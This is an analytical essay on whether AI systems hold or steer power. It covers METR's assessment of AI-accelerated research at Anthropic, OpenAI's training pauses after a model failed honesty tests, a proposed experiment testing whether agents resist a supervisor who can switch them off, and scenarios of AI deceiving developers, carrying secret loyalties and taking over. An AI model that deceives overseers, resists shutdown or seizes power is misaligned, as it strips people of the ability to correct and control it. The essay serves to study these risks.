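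METR carried out an outside check between August and October and concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's AI development had sped up, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models.

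METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, it would have risen to about 1.2 times that level without AI. That is a large contribution, but the comparison is with no AI systems, not with systems that had no aim or a different one. As with the river's effect on its valley, the figure therefore measures how much AI contributes to research but doesn't show how much AI steers it.

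METR found that people were still in control and that AI mostly served as an assistant, with some signs that its autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, broadly agreed. In a reply carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates of AI's value, and those using its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But a researcher can write code 12 times as fast without the company's models improving 12 times as fast, so how much people think an AI system helps them is a poor guide to how much it determines what happens.

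### When a developer says stop

The most direct evidence about opposition comes from developers who stopped their own systems. In August 2026, OpenAI halted the training of its most advanced models for two weeks after detecting safety risks in its next model, Astra, according to Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026). It paused training again in September after an incident with a research model. It resumed on October 1, after tightening security and cutting off the models' internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

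OpenAI also withheld a model, cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

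In each case, OpenAI stopped what it had decided to stop, and none of these accounts mentions a model trying to prevent the decision. So the models needed OpenAI's permission to steer anything that further training or a public release would have let them steer.

But the pauses are better evidence of what OpenAI could do than of whether the models would have resisted, given the chance. Nobody knows whether the models had an aim that a pause would frustrate, or whether they had any information about it beforehand. A model that would have resisted could therefore have behaved exactly like one that would not.

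The pauses also show only that OpenAI could stop training once it had noticed a problem, not how many problems it missed. In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production systems, but the two groups had not verified this.

A pause in training is narrower than a shutdown because it prevents a model from acquiring new abilities but leaves models already in use running. Cancelling a release keeps a model from the public, with the substantial exception that the developer can still use it internally. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. A company could therefore withhold a model from every customer and still let it shape the next generation of models.

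The pauses were also short. OpenAI could manage a stop of a few weeks, but it would have lost customers and investors if it had stopped for several years, and its competitors could have continued. Such commercial pressure can limit how long a developer can keep refusing permission, even when the off switch works perfectly.

### The missing experiment

None of these results shows a system steering for a goal of its own against people who tried to stop it. AI agents have sometimes acted without authorisation, and in August 2026 METR published an investigation of one hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. But unauthorised actions can still serve an assigned goal, just as a salesman may break his employer's rules to meet the employer's sales target.

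The evidence supports a weaker version of the third step. Some AI systems can steer a wide range of outcomes in pursuit of assigned goals, including outcomes that depend on people who initially disagree. There is some evidence that they can do this against simulated competitors. It is unclear how much they could steer if the people in charge of them seriously tried to stop them, and this matters most for deciding whether they have more than permitted power.

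An experiment could test this by varying the goal and the opposition together. Researchers could put an agent in charge of a simulated shop and tell it to make a profit, serve as many customers as possible, or waste as little stock as possible, with a target for each goal. A fourth condition, in which the agent has the same tools but no goal for the shop, would provide the baseline for the steering margins.

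The researchers then run each condition with no opposition, with a competing shop, and with a supervisor who tries to stop the agent. The supervisor has limited time and can cancel orders, change the instructions or switch the agent off. In half of the runs with a supervisor, the agent learns in advance that the supervisor will intervene. If the agent's margin falls to zero whenever the supervisor acts, it has only permitted power in this setting. If the margin stays well above zero, the agent is steering despite opposition. Human managers could do the same job against the same supervisor to show whether the agent is harder to stop than a person.

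Five runs for each combination of goal condition and opposition, as in Vending-Bench 2, would be too few. An agent that reached its target in three of five runs could have a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. With 30 successes in 50 runs, the range would narrow to between about 45% and 74%. At 50 runs each, the 12 combinations of four goal conditions and three kinds of opposition would require 600 runs. METR uses about 1,000 runs to estimate one model's time horizon, though a simulated year would take much longer than most of METR's tasks.

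The researchers could look for goals that nobody assigned by examining the runs in which the agent was given no goal. An agent that repeatedly restored some feature of the shop after the supervisor had changed it, and found new ways to do so when the old ones stopped working, would be steering toward a goal of its own. Failing to find such behaviour would be weaker evidence that the agent had no goals of its own, because an agent that recognised the experiment might behave differently in a real shop.

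## Counting AI systems when power becomes concentrated

The fourth step of the argument is to include AI systems that steer in assessments of concentrated power. This could change an assessment a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much power the systems have and who can redirect them.

### Who can hold concentrated power

80,000 Hours worries about a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions, and its profile covers only human holders of power. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if it becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Under their wording, an AI system could hold this power, but their examples are governments, company leaders and AI developers.

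Other researchers also attribute the power to whoever has the technology. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, singles out groups that own or have access to powerful AI systems. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents a network of about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, ownership and partnership. It treats AI models, like chips, as things that one organisation provides to another. An index that compared governments, technology companies, universities and civil society would also not count AI systems as actors.

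A map of the companies that own AI systems is often enough, for example when a hospital wants to know who could cut off its software. AI can also change who has power over whom without acting independently, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. But a map of owners shows who has power only while the systems do what their owners want. It looks the same whether a company controls its model or wrongly believes it does.

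### Humans or AI systems, deliberately or not

In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, sorts the possibilities by whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and by whether someone seeks to concentrate it or it becomes concentrated without anyone planning it. This table gives examples of the four combinations.

| | Humans end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
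|---|---|---|
| Someone seeks it | A head of state stages a coup with automated weapons | AI systems deceive their developers and take over |
| Nobody plans it | Wages collapse, and the owners of AI companies become rich enough to ignore everyone else | Companies and governments hand over one decision after another until people can't take them back |

Hadshar treats both divisions as matters of degree and expects most real cases to be mixtures. She also separates whether a concentration of power is planned from how fast it happens. Politicians who spend ten years dismantling a democracy are still seeking power. If competing companies release extremely persuasive AI systems before anyone has developed defences, most people could lose their influence within months without anyone intending it.

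One commenter objected that every system that survives seeks power, so no concentration of power is unplanned. Hadshar conceded that her term for the unplanned kind, "emergent", was vague, and suggested asking whether some actor is consciously trying to concentrate power. The steering definition supports a similar test. An executive who replaces her staff with AI systems steers her company's costs. If thousands of executives do the same, power may become concentrated as a result. If this would happen whatever any one of them wanted, no executive steers that result.

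Hadshar also distinguishes concentration from a power shift. After an AI takeover, a few AI systems might hold most of the power, or power might stay spread among many non-human actors. She has no firm view on which is more likely. Someone who counted only the number of actors holding power could miss a power shift, because that number might stay the same or even rise as people lost influence.

### AI-enabled coups

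A coup is the clearest case of people deliberately concentrating power, and a small group can carry one out. 80,000 Hours cites 60 troops overthrowing Dahomey's president in 1967 and ten soldiers staging a coup in Ghana in 1981. These groups succeed because everyone else doesn't resist, whether from fear, confusion or a belief that the plotters have wide support. So both rulers and plotters have depended on what large numbers of armed people decide to do.

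Automated forces would reduce that dependence. 80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI systems for a coup. A government might train them to obey a particular official instead of the law. Someone might give them a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to later systems they help build. Or an attacker with much better cyber capabilities could hack many of them at once.

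In all three cases, the intended holder of power is human. But the plotter would rely on AI systems that could overthrow a government, and anyone who could change the systems' aims could use them against him. 80,000 Hours notes that this reliance may deter some people, since a system that doesn't reliably share its user's goals might turn on him. A dictator may also find it harder to judge whether he could stop such systems than whether he could stop his generals.

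Seizing one government would also not be enough for the extreme concentration of power that 80,000 Hours has in mind, because no single government makes all the important decisions today. The government's leader would still have to overcome other countries, or the country would have to grow so much faster than the others that their resistance no longer mattered.

### A worked count

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each holder's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the effective number of holders, which is how many holders with equal shares would produce the same concentration.

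Suppose ten firms each hold 10% of the power in an industry. The sum of squares is 10 × 0.10² = 0.10, so there are ten effective holders. Now suppose all ten use the same AI model, and the model holds half of each firm's power. This means that if the model's aims diverged from the firms', half of what the firms can now bring about would follow the model's aims. The model then has 50% and each firm has 5%:

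0.50² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275

There are now only about 3.6 effective holders. If five of the firms used a second, independent model, each model would have 25%, and the effective number would be about 6.7.

| Who holds the power | Sum of squares | Effective holders | Share held by AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms, with AI as a tool | 0.10 | 10 | 0% |
| Ten firms and one shared model | 0.275 | 3.6 | 50% |
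| Ten firms and two independent models | 0.15 | 6.7 | 50% |
| Ten firms and ten independent models | 0.05 | 20 | 50% |
| Ten firms and a developer that can redirect the shared model | 0.275 | 3.6 | 0% |

The power shift, shown in the last column, doesn't move with concentration. With ten independent models, power is half as concentrated as it was with AI as a tool, yet AI systems hold half of it. If an outside developer can redirect the shared model, concentration is the same as if the model were independent, but the largest holder is the developer and no power has shifted to AI. If the developer is also one of the ten firms, it has 55% of the power, and the effective number falls to about 3.1.

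Counting AI systems can therefore make power look either more or less concentrated. With one shared model, the effective number falls below ten only if the model holds more than 2/11, or about 18%, of each firm's power. If its share is smaller, counting it as another holder raises the number above ten. The result also depends on whether the ten firms' copies of the model form one actor. If the model holds half of each firm's power and the copies act as one, the effective number is 3.6. If the copies would pursue separate aims and never cover for one another, they count as ten holders with 5% each, and the effective number is 20.

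The effective number is a poor guide to who could outvote or block whom. Suppose the industry settles a common technical standard by majority, with votes in proportion to power. The shared model needs only one firm's support to win, while all ten firms together have exactly half the votes and can't pass anything without the model. With two independent models, six firms could join with either one and defeat the other. This option matters more to the firms than the rise in the effective number from 3.6 to 6.7 suggests.

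All these shares are invented, and nobody has measured what fraction of a firm's power its AI systems hold. While the shared model defers to the firms, ten is the better count of who is directing events. The figure of 3.6 describes what would happen if the model stopped deferring and nobody could correct it.

Shares also have to add up to 100%, but the total amount of power isn't fixed. If the model doubles what every firm can do, each firm's share falls from 10% to 5%. Counting this way would show a loss, although each firm can still do everything it could do before and might not notice any loss.

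### Whether people lose what AI systems gain

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. He argues that one actor's gain is always another's loss when the power is illegitimate power over others, but not when it is the power to do things ("power-to"). A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients may be able to do more too. Arguments that AI systems will seek power are mainly about power-to, so they don't by themselves show that people will be disempowered.

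Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over her players, but they have agreed to it and benefit from it, so she doesn't dominate them. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for example because food or shelter is out of reach. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.

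AI systems might dominate people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering, but Bales points out that these reasons apply only to systems in a middle range of ability. Weaker systems couldn't control people, and much stronger ones would gain little from human work and have little to fear from resistance. Force would also have to be more attractive than trade. A system that attacked people would risk retaliation, possibly with the help of other AI systems, and it might get the same work more safely by paying them.

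This argument concerns systems that use their power over people. Bales accepts that if AI systems controlled armies and economies and had no concern for people, they would probably dominate people in Pettit's sense even if they never interfered.

Incapacitation doesn't require the middle range, because a system could take land or energy that people need without seeking anything from them. How much it would take depends on its goals. A system that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very little, while one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more. Disenfranchisement also becomes more likely when goals are this broad. In one of Bales's cases, people keep the Earth and live well there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Few people would notice a loss in their daily lives, but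 humanity would have no say in most of what happened.

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, with systems that are far more capable than people and pursue goals that nothing would satisfy. He considers the case for expecting such systems speculative and the question unsettled. He also sets aside a much less demanding possibility, that many systems with modest goals together disempower people.

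Because the steering definition includes success against resistance, it brings back some of the rivalry that Bales removes from power-to. A cure for cancer leaves everyone better able to get what they want, but if people want a clinic in the east and an AI system wants it in the west, their chances of success can't add up to more than 100%. As AI systems got better at winning such disputes, people would lose power over the outcomes, even while becoming richer and healthier. People wouldn't see this loss if AI systems happened to want the same things they did, since the disputes wouldn't arise.

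### Power that nobody gains

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of the United States' GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that kept relying on people would fall behind, and those that stopped would have less reason to do what people wanted.

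States that rely on oil revenue show how this might work, since governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens tend to be less responsive to them. A commenter on Hadshar's essay replies that Norway was already a rich democracy when it began earning a lot from oil, and remained one. Norway's example is encouraging, but it is only one country, and oil provides far less of its income than AI might provide in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

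Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may live comfortably on dividends or public payments while making a shrinking share of the decisions. In the absolute form, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Growth figures could be excellent in both cases, so they suggest tracking other measures, such as AI's share of GDP, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI.

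An invented example shows how power can disappear without passing to anyone. Ten delivery companies serve a town, and their night deliveries keep people awake. If the drivers want to end night deliveries, they can strike, with a 60% chance of success. If they don't want to end them, the deliveries continue, so the drivers' steering margin is 0.6. Then all ten companies replace their drivers with automated vans, and the margin falls to zero. No manager has gained the power the drivers lost, because a company that stopped delivering at night would lose its customers to the other nine, and night deliveries would continue. A manager who likes night deliveries is lucky, in Dowding's sense, because the deliveries would continue whatever she wanted.

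A count based on shares can't detect this loss, because the shares add up to 100% however little anyone can do. An observer would have to look at the margins themselves, and should also check what groups could achieve, since the ten managers could agree to end night deliveries and the town council could ban them.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson mainly objects that people at the top would be able to make such agreements. He accepts that most people could lose their influence this way. But the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would still be in charge, and AI systems that were truthful and did what these leaders wanted would warn them of any approaching disaster. A few dozen people should be able to coordinate to avoid it. Davidson also expects humans to keep most of the wealth, because someone will own the AI systems and receive what they earn. He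 concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on AI systems that don't share people's goals or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He guesses that either of these is about ten times as likely as *everyone* losing power while AI systems are successfully aligned.

Davidson then tries to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their AI systems divert most of what they produce to ends that are worthless to people, though without seeking power. Anyone who refuses to use the systems falls behind. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger, companies stop selling the more truthful ones, and people adopt ideologies that justify what they are already doing. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than a coup or a deliberate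 AI takeover.

In a reply below Davidson's essay, a commenter, apparently Kulveit, questions whether the people nominally in charge would have real control. British customs officers have collected revenue in the monarch's name for centuries, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend it. AI systems in a ministry might similarly serve the ministry and its procedures, leaving the minister to approve what the systems propose. Another commenter objects that kings were forced to give up their power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after each defied Parliament. On that reading, the monarchy is a better analogy for a violent takeover, after which rulers elsewhere prudently give up power.

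Both sides could agree to check whether a ministry's AI systems would change course if the minister changed her mind. If they would, power is concentrated among humans, as Davidson expects. If they would carry on as before and she couldn't make them stop, her office no longer gives her power, even if she keeps her legal authority. The same test applies to wealth. A shareholder whose AI adviser invests for her can buy what she likes with the proceeds, but she may have no influence on what the companies do. Davidson's argument about ownership is therefore a better reply to the fear of poverty than to the fear of lost influence.

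### Wider access, more models and refusals

To counter concentrated power, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI systems widely when this is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and auditors. Suppose that only one of the ten firms in the worked count has the model and so holds 55% of the power, while the others hold 5% each. If the model is an obedient tool, giving all ten firms equal use of it raises the effective number of holders from 3.1 to 10. But if the model would follow its own aims, or an outside developer's, the number is 3.6 whether one firm uses it or all ten do, so wider access doesn't protect the firms from the model or its developer.

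It could also help people who want to misuse the model. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, the risk of someone using them to make biological weapons would be much lower. Sharing a model only with auditors avoids most of this danger, but then most people depend on the auditors.

Using several models helps with the problem that wider access doesn't solve, provided the models are independent. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) warns that when many firms build on the same few models, they share a dependency that no firm can see on its own, and one fault can affect them all at once. Models from different developers may still have learned similar preferences from similar data, and they may depend on the same suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, found that concentration increases further up the chain. Stead and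 Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that three companies controlled over two thirds of the computing capacity for AI.

A chip supplier's power usually differs from a developer's because the supplier can withhold chips but can't redirect a model that is already running. Two models on the same chips are therefore exposed to the same interruption, but their aims remain independent. If each model independently has a 5% chance of having a secret loyalty, adding a second model raises the chance that at least one is disloyal to nearly 10%, but the chance that both are disloyal is only 0.25%. A firm that compares the two models' advice may also notice when they disagree.

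The firm must also be able to act on what it notices. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that a decision must be contestable in practice, and that it isn't enough for another product to exist in theory. A firm that would need two years to move to another model is in much the same position during those years as a firm with no alternative.

A third proposal is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human soldiers already provide this check, since they can refuse orders both as organisations and as individuals. AI systems that refused to take part in a coup would preserve some of that check.

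Copies of one model would be a different kind of check from a crowd of people, however. Suppose any one of a hundred officers could ruin a plot by reporting it, and each has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The plot would stay secret about 0.6% of the time. Now replace the officers with copies of a model that either all report the plot or all stay silent. Even if there is a 95% chance that training has made them report it, the plot would stay secret 5% of the time, more than eight times as often. Real officers' decisions aren't independent either, because they share loyalties and fears, but a single software update could change every copy's decision at once.

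AI systems could also refuse legitimate orders by mistake. If one order in a million is part of an attempted coup, and a system wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate orders, it will refuse about 10,000 legitimate orders for every illegitimate one it receives. A government could hardly work like that, so it would be more practical for a suspicious order to trigger a review by several people, perhaps from different institutions, than for the system's judgement to be final. Training systems to follow the law would make refusals more predictable, but would do little to stop a ruler who could change the law first.

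An AI system that can only refuse to help has narrow power. It can prevent a coup that needs its help, but it can't choose who governs instead. A system that actively fought the plotters would need far more power and could do more harm if it misjudged the situation.

The veto may really belong to the developer. A developer that decides what counts as seizing power and can retrain the system could exempt itself from the rule while everyone else remains bound by it. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Requiring several institutions to approve changes to the rule would limit the developer's veto, but honest mistakes in the rule would also take longer to correct.

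### Whether AI rulers would be worse than human ones

Hadshar doesn't think it's obvious that power held by a few humans is better than power held by AI systems. The people who end up with concentrated power may be those most willing to seize it, and 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI systems could be less selfish and more competent than people, and that refusing to hand over decisions to them might be a grave mistake.

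Even a cruel ruler usually wants the human species to continue. Bales points out that leaving decisions to AI systems with no concern for people would remove this safeguard against extinction. He adds that it matters who loses power, since a brutal dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, though Bales says that wouldn't be a reason to create them.

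The comparison therefore depends on what the holders want, which nobody can know in advance, and on whether anyone could correct them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone doesn't establish catastrophe, because an account of how it leads there must also explain why the available means of correction fail. Death has at least limited how long human rulers could rule. A dictator with loyal AI systems could have them enforce his wishes after he died, and 80,000 Hours fears that this could preserve one person's values permanently. On the steering definition, he would stop having power at his death, because he could no longer want anything different. The systems would then hold it, even if they kept following his instructions and nobody in the country noticed a change.
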